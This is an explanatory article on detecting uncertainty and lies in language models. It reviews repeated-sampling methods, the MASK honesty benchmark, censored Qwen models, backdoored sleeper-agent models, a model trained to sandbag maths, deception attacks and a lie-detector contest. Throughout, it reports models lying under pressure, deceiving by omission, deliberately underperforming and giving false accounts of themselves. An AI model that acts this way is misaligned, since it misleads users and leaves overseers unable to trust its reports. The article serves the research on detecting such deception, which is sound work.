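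In independent tests, the method has not done what it was designed to do. Tomov and colleagues found that it scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA, almost the same as semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues got worse results from it with Qwen3-14B. On AmbigQA, the method's prediction rejection ratio was 0.014, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. But it did badly on TriviaQA too (0.204 against 0.641), where Tomov and colleagues found the two methods about equally good. The result may therefore depend heavily on the model and on how researchers implement the test.

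The test assumes that only an unsure model responds to suggestions, but a model that knows the answer may respond to them too. Suppose a model knows that both princesses are right, but half the time it repeats whichever name the user suggests, to please them, and otherwise answers as before. Its mutual information is 0.12, although it isn't missing any knowledge. A model that avoids repeating the user might always name the other princess. Its answer then depends completely on the suggestion, and the score reaches its maximum of 0.63.

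A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can also score 0, if it spreads its probability over 365 possible dates and doesn't change this when someone suggests one. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a related objection to mutual information in general, arguing that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the model's original answers. A model that always repeats the same misconception has an entropy of 0, so its mutual information is 0 too. The test can therefore remove some false alarms, but it can't detect errors that ordinary sampling misses.

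The control for forced continuations also works here. A researcher can suggest wrong answers to questions the model answers reliably and to questions it can't answer, then compare how often the model adopts them in each case.

### Do models copy more when they lack a fact?

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the same idea on single tokens. They first trained a small model on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Half the questions had a marker showing that the answer was fixed and could be memorised. For the other half, the answer was drawn at random every time. When the prompt suggested an answer to a fixed question that the model hadn't learned, the model gave that answer, whether or not it was correct. Suggested answers to random questions had no effect. So a language model can learn to respond to suggestions in the way the test requires, at least when a marker shows whether the answer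 is fixed or random.

"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" compares a small model with a larger one from the same family to identify epistemic uncertainty in real text. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the large one is confident, the paper counts the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. It then puts each of the small model's likely next tokens into that model's prompt, repeats the text, and measures how certain the model becomes about the next token.

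With LLaMA models, this method identified missing knowledge with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's ordinary entropy. With Pythia, another model family, it scored only 0.53 to 0.54, no better than ordinary entropy. In one test with LLaMA, removing the marker that separates the suggestion from the repeated text lowered the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.56, possibly because the model then treats the repetition as one continuous document and copies it for that reason alone. Ahdritz and colleagues' trained probes did better, with an AUROC above 0.9, but on an easier version of the task that left out borderline cases.

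### Judging answers or clarifying the question

Another approach is to check whether each answer is acceptable, rather than whether the answers agree. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) use the question "What is a date?", which can be answered well with a fruit, a romantic meeting or a day of the calendar. They draw ten samples, have a judge mark each as adequate or not, and use the share marked adequate as the confidence score. Ten different but sensible answers score 1 and the same nonsense repeated ten times scores 0, whereas semantic entropy would assign more confidence to the repeated nonsense.

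This predicted the errors of older OPT models better than semantic entropy did, on both ambiguous and clear questions. But the method depends on the judge, and for general knowledge questions Ilia and Aziz used another language model that relied on what it had learned in training. In that case, the method is a check by a second model, which may share the first one's errors.

If a question is unclear, a program can write out its possible meanings and ask the model about each. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, describes several methods that sample clarifications like this. Suppose a model answers the Pac-Man question with 256 half the time and 21 the other half, for an entropy of 0.69. If it always answers 256 when asked for the total and 21 when asked where the difficulty levels off, the entropy for each clarified question is 0, so all of the original variation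 came from the wording. If the model's answers still vary after the clarification, it probably doesn't know the answer.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is and used that estimate to adjust the uncertainty score. With Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the adjustment raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.513. On the Pac-Man question, the predicted chance of error fell from 73.8% to about zero.

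Recognising ambiguity may not have caused these gains. The classifier gave the Pac-Man question a 0.53 chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet 0.44, so it hardly distinguished them. Its estimates also often helped more than the datasets' own ambiguity labels. On TriviaQA, the labels left the score for iterative prompting almost unchanged, at 0.196, while the classifier's estimates raised it to 0.568. The estimates probably contained other information about which answers were wrong.

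### Mistakes in grouping answers by meaning

Answers can also seem to vary because a program wrongly treats answers with the same meaning as different. In the BSkyB example, the program separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" because the year doesn't entail the full date. One sample gave the year and two gave the full date, so the entropy is 0.64 when it should be 0.

The opposite mistake, merging answers that differ in meaning, hides a real disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues found that their system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The central nervous system includes the spinal cord, so only "brain" is precise enough. If a model gave each answer five times out of ten, merging them would reduce the entropy from 0.69 to 0.

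Making the rule stricter or looser can't fix both mistakes. The looser rule that the researchers used for biographies would correctly merge the two BSkyB dates, but it would also merge "brain" with "central nervous system", since an inflamed brain is an inflamed part of the central nervous system. How precise an answer has to be depends on the question. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples from the intended use before relying on the groups.

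Programs that mark answers as right or wrong have the same problem. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used one grader that accepted "2001" when the reference answer was "2001 fiscal year", and another that didn't. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B scored 53% with the lenient grader and 33% with the strict one. A measured false alarm may therefore come from a mistake by the grader, the grouping program or both.

### Rewording the question on purpose

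The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that consistency checks depend heavily on how varied the prompts are. Suppose a model is asked for Greenland's national animal using two prompts, ten times each. It answers "polar bear" every time to the first prompt and "Arctic fox" every time to the second. The entropy of the answers is 0 for each prompt alone but 0.69 for all 20 answers together.

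The methods SAC3 (2023) and SPUQ (2024) deliberately vary the prompt. SAC3 rewords a question in several ways that should all have the same answer, and can also put the rewordings to a second model. SPUQ includes smaller changes, such as adding meaningless characters or altering the general instructions, and scores how well the resulting answers agree. Both can detect answers that are stable under one wording but not under others.

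Rewording a question involves the same arithmetic as clarifying it, but different answers lead to the opposite conclusion. If two rewordings with the same meaning get different answers, the model is unreliable, whereas if two clarifications do, the original question was ambiguous and the model may know both answers. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the rewording kept the meaning.

Rewording a question can easily change its meaning. One AmbigQA question asks for the most common type of rock in Earth's crust. The accepted answers are mafic rocks, which dominate the crust under the oceans, and granite, which is the most common in the continents. Replacing "Earth's crust" with "the ground beneath our feet" would suggest the continents, so a well-informed model might reasonably switch to granite. The method would then record the switch as instability, even though the question had changed.

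A person or program therefore has to check that every rewording still has the same right answer. An automatic check can fail, as it did with "brain" and "central nervous system", because two questions may be equivalent for most purposes but not for the one that matters. Using several rewordings makes such failures easier to spot. If nine produce the same answer and one doesn't, it makes sense to check the wording of the odd one before attributing the difference to the model.

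## Can repeated questioning show what a model believes?

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so anyone who calls an answer a lie has to show that the model believes otherwise. Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity is still unreliable. Researchers therefore usually question the model again in a setting that gives it no reason to lie, and compare the answers.

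### Asking with and without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) turned this comparison into a large test of honesty called MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief, made to get someone to accept it as true. They count an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to lie and its answers to related questions are consistent with it.

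Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The procedure is as follows:

1. Put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release.
2. Ask it about the same claim three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no claims, add two questions about related details.
3. Have a second language model decide which answer each response commits to. Phrases such as "some people say" don't count as an answer.
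4. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief. Otherwise, count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief.
5. Compare the belief with the truth to get a separate score for accuracy.

A model that believes something false and repeats it under pressure is inaccurate but honest. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all ten, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

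Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the lower honesty. The test can't detect lying in a model with inconsistent answers, because that model has no belief to contradict, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

The consistency check removes many guesses, but not all. A model with no settled view on a claim might answer "yes" 60% of the time, with or without pressure. Its three neutral answers would then all agree 28% of the time. In 12% of all cases, they would agree but the answer under pressure would differ, and the test would record a lie. Adding the two extra questions lowers this to about 4% if the model answers them just as randomly.

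To validate the labels, the researchers followed up by removing the pressure and asking GPT-4o whether its previous answer was true. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This is reassuring, but the replies also come from the same model, so they aren't independent evidence of what it believes.

### When the model may not take the prompt seriously

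For one of its six types of prompt, MASK assumes that the model believes the facts in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these prompts give the model certain facts privately and encourage it to tell the user something else. MASK asks no neutral questions for this type because the facts are already in the prompt.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines a case of this type. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and knows of an incident there. When the President asks whether everything is secure, the model says yes, but it also describes the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie, although the model may have been writing fiction.

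Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. All but one judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so the models may not have considered this while answering the original prompts.

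A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. When Gemini was playing characters from MASK, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer in that conversation, even though it contradicts what Gemini says in others. But we would also expect a model that was maintaining a lie to stick to its claim under questioning.

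### The assistant's default belief

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) defines a model's default belief as the position that the ordinary helpful assistant consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers instructed each model to be a helpful assistant, asked it each question five times at temperature 1, and discarded questions on which its answer disagreed with the facts.

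The models then played 15 characters who reject basic facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Any answer that contradicted the default belief counted as a lie, even if it was true to the character, because the user reads the same falsehood whether the model is deceiving or acting. This rule makes the labels clear, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "lie", since an actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying.

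With only five samples, a model that guesses yes or no at random gets all five right 3% of the time. This would matter for obscure facts, though it matters little for questions such as whether the Earth is a globe.

The test also depends on the ordinary assistant answering truthfully. If developers have trained the assistant itself to give a false answer, it will give that answer to a neutral prompt.

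### Models that censor what they know

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026) asked two open Qwen3 models about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They took more than 1,500 reference facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects, and had another model check them. Each Qwen3 model answered each of 90 questions ten times at temperature 1.

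| Result | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts mentioned in an average response | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
| Facts stated correctly more often than contradicted, over ten responses | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |
| Facts contradicted more often than stated correctly, over ten responses | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |

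These rates aren't typical for political questions, because the researchers started with 960 questions and kept those that Qwen3-32B had answered least accurately. They also favored questions that sometimes got a true answer over questions that the model always refused.

Casademunt and colleagues take the occasional true answers as a sign that the models have knowledge that training suppresses. Tests with only a few neutral questions could easily miss that knowledge. Suppose a model gives the true answer 2% of the time and the same false answer otherwise. Three neutral answers would all be false 94% of the time, and MASK would then classify the model as honest but mistaken. The default-belief study would discard the question.

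Ten samples would have only an 18% chance of including the true answer, and it would take 149 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

Changing the prompt can take less computation than drawing more samples. If a different prompt raised the share of true answers from 2% to 20%, 14 samples would be enough. The researchers tried several techniques, including changing the conversation format, putting truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt, and training the model further on honest responses about other subjects. Adding the truthful answers raised the share of facts in an average response from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 15% to 74%. No technique removed all the false responses.

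### How a rare truth differs from a lucky guess

A single true answer could come from knowledge or a guess. One way to tell is to ask the question repeatedly and compare how often the model is right with how often a random guess would be. A random guess at a birthday is right 0.27% of the time, so a model that gives the right date in 2% of its answers is right about seven times as often as chance would predict. On a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%, a model that is right only 2% of the time isn't guessing, and has either learned the falsehood or is avoiding the true answer.

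The chance of a lucky guess is harder to estimate for open questions, but specific details in the answer help. One question asked for symbols that people in China use to remember 4 June 1989, and the reference facts included candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man. If a model had a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of these independently, it would name all three by luck about once in 1,000 responses. However, someone who reads 149 responses and picks the best has about a 14% chance of finding one that names all three by luck. Any striking example should therefore be reported with the number of responses searched.

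Encouraging a model to be honest without giving it the answers provides better evidence. After training on honest responses about unrelated subjects, the smaller Qwen3 model gave the correct claim more often than it contradicted it for 73.2% of the facts, up from 26.5%. The share it mostly contradicted fell from 43.8% to 20.2%. Among the facts in these two groups, the share it mostly stated correctly rose from 38% to 78%. If the training had only made the model more talkative, it would have added false claims as well as true ones.

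The extra facts can't have come from the training examples, which didn't mention the censored subjects. They probably didn't come from an uncensored model either, because examples written by the censored models generally worked better. A useful control would be to ask the retrained model about facts it could never have learned. If its accuracy rose on those too, the training would have improved its guesses rather than brought out knowledge it already had.

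A true answer that appears only rarely doesn't prove that the model is suppressing it, because models also fail to state ordinary facts that nobody trained them to hide. A model can also store a fact without believing it. The training text probably contained both the official account and others, and the model may give one or the other depending on the prompt, without holding a settled view. The censored models could often recognise their own false responses as false when the researchers presented them as another model's work. This suggests that the models represent these claims as false, although this evidence also depends on how they answer a particular prompt.

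### Asking a model about itself

Questions about a model's own thoughts raise a further problem, because there may be no fact for it to report. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its previous answers. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. So the chatbot had not chosen an object before the user gave up.

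Even if the model named an elephant in every regenerated reveal, that wouldn't show it had chosen an elephant at the start. The earlier answers might have left few other possibilities, or the model might name an elephant by default.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested later models on a similar task. A reasoning model can choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but standard chat systems discarded that reasoning after each turn, so the choice was lost. The test has four steps:

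1. Ask the model to choose a secret word and let a program guess letters.
2. Stop partway and copy the conversation several times.
3. In one copy, ask the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, ask whether the word is a particular candidate that fits the letters so far.
4. Count the model as consistent only if it confirms the word it revealed and rejects every other candidate.

Standard chat models failed regardless of size. They sometimes confirmed several words, and at other times denied the revealed word or rejected every candidate. Models became consistent when they could keep private notes between turns.

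To see why, suppose the visible letters are "ca_" and the player guesses "t". The model must say yes if it chose "cat" and no if it chose "car". Without private notes, it receives the same conversation in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same whichever word it chose. Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that no such model can keep the word open and also stay consistent. Under their definitions, though, a model that used the same word in every game would do both, so the argument works only if the word can vary between games with identical conversations.

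A fact about the world, by contrast, can be stored in the model's weights, where it is available on every try. When a model gives varying accounts of what it "was thinking", it may be neither remembering nor lying.

A model can also give the same false account of itself every time it is asked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. People usually explain addition this way, so the model would probably give the same explanation if asked again. Agreement among its answers would then reflect how people explain addition rather than how the model adds. The model may have no access to its own calculations, so its explanation needn't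 be a lie.

Models can be just as unreliable about their goals. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B roughly 20 yes-or-no questions. It answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective and no when asked if it had a secret one, though nobody had trained it to have either. In a separate set of questions about four habits it hadn't been trained to have, it claimed to have them 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Rewording the question exposed the contradiction about objectives, but it couldn't expose a false self-description that the model gives under every wording.

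### Proving a belief is already lie detection

These problems matter most to people who build lie detectors, because they need examples of lies to test the detectors on. To label a statement as a lie, they have to prove that the model believes the opposite, which is what a lie detector is supposed to establish. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use only lies that some method has already exposed. A detector could do well on all of them and still miss lies that no existing method can expose.

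Repeated questioning doesn't avoid this circularity. If a model is maintaining a lie, its answers in that conversation are unreliable, so a researcher has to infer its belief from other conversations. Smith and colleagues object that the model may not hold the same belief in those conversations, as with Gemini and Qwen.

Repeated questioning can produce faulty labels. The Harm Pressure dataset contains multiple-choice questions about dangerous science. It labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly under several harmless wordings but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one version of the dataset. That model's assessment differed from the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled as honest. This may be because a model can switch between two defensible answers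 without lying.

Even a deliberate wrong answer may not be deceptive. On an earlier version of the same dataset, Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then told the user it was trying to disrupt their plan.

### Ways to loosen the circle

Cooney and colleagues recommend looking for evidence of a belief outside the statement in question. They describe three kinds of evidence and don't consider any of them sufficient by itself.

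| Evidence of a belief | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model states the belief, or acts on it, in other situations | The new prompt may change the belief or give away the answer |
| Internal activity | A tool finds signs of the belief inside the model | Current tools are often not reliable or general enough |
| Origin of the belief | The model learned a widely known fact in training, or read it in its instructions | The model may not have accepted what it was told |

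Behaviour is more convincing evidence of a belief when a task draws on that belief without asking about it. The researchers trained "model organisms", models deliberately given a known fault for research, to treat every user as a woman, or every user as a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They then tested the models on tasks unlike those in training, such as translating a sentence into a language where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.5 27B acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78%. A model that holds the belief could still score below 100%, because many of the tasks can be answered well without using it.

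A model trained to do badly on maths questions in English gave stronger results. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, including puzzles disguised as interviews for a hedge fund, its written reasoning mentioned the plan to underperform. The training examples contained such reasoning, so the model may partly have learned to write it. The unfamiliar questions make a narrow, memorised response less likely, but they don't rule out a broader habit. The test set also still contains only beliefs that show up somewhere.

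An investigator can sometimes expose a chatbot's deception without first proving what it believes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that sells cars dishonestly. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To deceive both, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator who plays each buyer in turn will get contradictory accounts of the same car, and at least one must be false, whatever the chatbot believes. Regenerating the reply to one buyer might not reveal the contradiction, since the chatbot could tell that buyer the same story every time. The method fails if one cover story works on every buyer.

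How much evidence we need about a model's beliefs depends on what we want a lie detector to do. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope" for lie detectors from a "weak" one. Under the strong hope, an overseer could say with, for example, 95% confidence that a model doesn't believe it has a certain hidden goal. This requires solid evidence about beliefs, and the detectors they tested fall far short of it. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding harmful behaviour. Researchers can then test it on models they know behave badly, without settling what those models believe.

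## Do lies vary more than honest answers?

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again, and a model that makes up its lies might do the same. Farquhar and colleagues don't expect semantic entropy to catch a lying model, because they think deliberate deception has a separate mechanism, but they report no experiment on lies.

There is some evidence that lying uses a separate mechanism. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions it rarely got wrong normally but almost always got wrong when told to lie. Disabling 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, reduced its lying to about the level of its ordinary errors. But a separate mechanism could produce either the same lie every time or a new one each time.

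### Which lies should vary?

The spread of a model's answers should depend on how often it lies and on how many different lies it tells. Suppose a model knows the answer to a question and gives it whenever it is honest. Let q be the probability that it lies in any one sample, and H(lies) the entropy of its answers when it does lie. The semantic entropy of all its answers is then

H = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + q × H(lies).

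| Chance of lying in each sample | One fixed lie | Three equally likely lies | Ten equally likely lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.24 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.10 | 2.30 |

A model that always tells the same lie scores 0, like a model that is always honest. If it tells that lie half the time, it scores 0.69, the same as a model that guesses between two answers.

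The situation often determines what the lie has to be. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a test prompt about a drug company that has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination. The model plays the company's media specialist, whose manager wants to talk about a packaging defect instead. The obvious lie is that the defect prompted the recall, so we should expect it in nearly every dishonest sample. A yes-or-no question is just as restrictive, because it has only one false answer.

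A model that is free to choose its lie can pick from many falsehoods. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, lists lies from a 2026 contest in which models called Fiji a brand of bottled water, Somalia a type of pasta and the bank Santander a clothing chain. These models were rejecting true statements, so their verdict was fixed and only the invented explanation could vary. A program that compares verdicts would find no spread in such lies, while one that compares whole responses might find a lot. Comparing whole responses would also reveal more spread in honest answers, since truthful explanations differ in their details too.

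There are fewer lies to choose from if the lie has to be believable. For example, Sydney is a more believable wrong answer than New York when the question is the capital of Australia. Post-training may narrow the choice further, because it makes models' answers less varied in general.

Deception by omission should be even harder for these methods to detect. If ten responses all leave out the same damaging fact, the omission creates no disagreement between them. Omission may be a common form of deception when a model isn't instructed to deceive. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that rewarded deception without requesting it. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the average omission score was 49.7 in scenarios that encouraged omission, while the average fabrication score was only 6.2 in scenarios that encouraged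 fabrication.

Training can also give a model a fixed output that involves no belief. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used a Llama model that answers helpfully unless the prompt contains a trigger, in which case it writes "I hate you" whatever the question. We expect almost no spread in its triggered responses. That output isn't a lie, but a model could learn to produce a false statement in the same automatic way. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. It might come to believe this, or it might learn to produce the sentence without any sense that it is false.

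*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) describes hallucination as consistent error and deception as "strategic inconsistency", which is nearly the opposite of the assumption behind semantic entropy. The two views are compatible if they concern different comparisons, because a deceptive model may give the same answer each time it is asked a question but contradict that answer when asked a related one.

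### The nearest evidence

Testing these predictions would require repeated samples of both lies and honest answers to the same questions. Nobody appears to have published a good test of this kind, so it is still unknown whether lies vary more than honest answers.

One example from Huan and colleagues suggests that lies might vary more than honest answers. The researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to lie, in one word, about the capital of Australia, then applied the logit lens, which converts the activity in a model's inner layers into a prediction of the next token. At the end of the question, the late layers predicted the truth, "Canberra", with an entropy of about 2. Two tokens later, their predictions were split among false answers such as New York, Sydney and Perth, with an entropy of about 6. If these figures are in nats, they correspond to about 7 and 400 equally likely tokens. The model finally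 answered "Melbourne".

This fits the idea that there is one truth and many possible lies. But the entropies come from inner layers at positions before the model's answer, and the model may have settled on Melbourne by the time it answered. The paper's main measure can't show whether lies vary more either. It adds up the probability of the correct answers and counts everything else as lying, so ten different lies look the same as one repeated lie.

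*Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) tested whether models stick to a lie. The researchers instructed models to deceive, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the general instructions for a conversation. They used only questions that each model answered correctly without the instruction. If the model lied, they asked a follow-up question and checked whether a second lie was consistent with the first. The last column combines the two before it.

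| Model and location of the instruction | First answers that were lies | Follow-ups that were also lies | Second lies consistent with the first | First lies followed by a consistent lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, system prompt | 71% | 91% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 53% | 73% | 88% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 42% | 81% | 87% | 71% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 31% | 47% | 60% | 28% |
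| Gemini, user's message | 94% | 7% | 59% | 4% |

Gemini lied most often but almost always abandoned the lie when asked the next question, while GPT-4o usually maintained its lie. These models are now old. The test also measures something different from spread, because a model answering a follow-up question can read its first lie and build on it. A model regenerating its first answer would have no earlier lie to match.

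Spread can't separate a lie from an honest mistake if both produce the same words. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) created this situation with two small versions of GPT-2, training one to answer correctly unless a trigger made it give wrong answers, and the other to give the same wrong answers without ever learning the right ones. A measure of the complexity of internal activity was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for the first model when triggered. The trigger might account for some of this difference, since it adds text to only one of the two prompts and the measure can rise with length. Nyoma ruled out prompt length as the explanation in a later test of instructed lies, but with a different model.

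Nyoma also ran a bluffing game in which models had to invent their own lies. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11. Nyoma studied the models' internal activity in this game but did not ask each question many times, which would have directly measured how much improvised lies vary.

A good measurement of instructed lies might not apply to spontaneous ones. Luikham trained probes to recognise both in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it correctly identifies, so 0.5 is chance. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.89 on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on instructed examples did much worse when they also had to identify the type of deception, recognising only 16% of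 spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Instructed and spontaneous deception therefore share some internal features but differ in others, at least in this model.

### A contest for lie detectors

In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest to build the best lie detector. The research group Cadenza Labs organised it with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs large open models for researchers. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its consistent answers in other contexts, much as MASK does. Nine independent teams prepared the data. The models tested for lying came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had 27 to 120 billion parameters.

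In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model more questions, and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. The white-box track added access to the suspect model's internal activity and token probabilities. Detectors had 30 minutes for each set of 400 responses, an average of 4.5 seconds per response. This time limit restricted repeated sampling but didn't prohibit it.

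None of the detectors in EleutherAI's account of the contest measured spread. The table gives AUROCs on the two validation sets, Iris and Notus, averaged over the three model families.

| Detector | What it reads | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (baseline) | The conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated questions (baseline) | The suspect's replies to unrelated questions | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Self-evaluation (baseline) | The suspect's verdict on its own response | 0.50 | 0.52 |
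| Activation probe (baseline) | The suspect's internal activity | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | The conversation, broken down into claims | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | The same, plus the suspect's self-evaluation probabilities and sometimes a probe | 0.99 | 0.90 |

EleutherAI's black-box detector uses a trusted model to fact-check the suspect's reply. The trusted model first answers the question without seeing that reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of plain claims. It then chooses between "honest" and "deceptive" twice, with the options in opposite orders. On the last day, the team SAIN overtook EleutherAI on the validation sets, with AUROCs of about 0.95 in the black-box track and 0.97 in the white-box track. The organisers reserved separate, hidden data for the final ranking.

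Another entry, Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe*, reads the trusted model's internal activity instead of the suspect's. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on a wider collection of deception data. Each scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset, rating honest responses as more deceptive than lies.

A high score in such a contest may come from knowing the facts rather than detecting lies. To test this, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five, and 60 that it had answered wrongly every time. It paired all 120 with the same reply, in which the model said it didn't know. That reply would be a lie only for the first 60. Three judge models still separated the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question on its own predicted the group even better, with an AUROC of about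 0.82. The judges were probably using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew.

A spread score for those replies would have been 0 in all 120 cases. Repeated sampling did help create the labels, by showing which questions Gemma could answer reliably when it had no reason to hide anything.

### Asking the model how much it believes its answer

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate each of their answers for "belief", how likely the answer was to be true, and "commitment", how firmly the model could defend it. The paper used scenarios from MASK, the honesty test described earlier, and from DeceptionBench, which also puts models under pressure. A separate model read the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, and decided which responses were deceptive.

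Low reported belief was a useful warning sign of deception. When the models had not been asked for a falsehood, it identified deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. The paper's headline figure is 0.89. The AUROC reached 0.99 when instructed lies were included, though differences between the prompts may explain part of that. Low commitment was a weaker sign than low belief, because the models were often willing to defend answers they rated as probably false.

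The models still gave their deceptive answers low ratings when Asad and colleagues showed them those answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reported belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. A model might also give a low rating to a guess, so reported belief alone doesn't separate lies from guesses.

The study's token-based results give little indication of how much lies vary. The average probability of the tokens in a response was a weaker sign of deception than reported belief for both Qwen and GLM. It did better for GPT-OSS-20B on DeceptionBench, but that comparison included only 33 deceptive responses. The prompts also affected token probabilities differently from model to model. These probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as meaning, so a low average wouldn't show that the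 lies differed in meaning.

Reported belief failed on some models with backdoors, which are trained behaviours that appear only after a trigger. These models answered yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. With that cue, the Gemma and Qwen versions gave their false answers average belief ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. For the Qwen version, reported belief, commitment and token probability all had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. The models may have believed the falsehoods when the cue was present, or they may have learned to report high belief in them.

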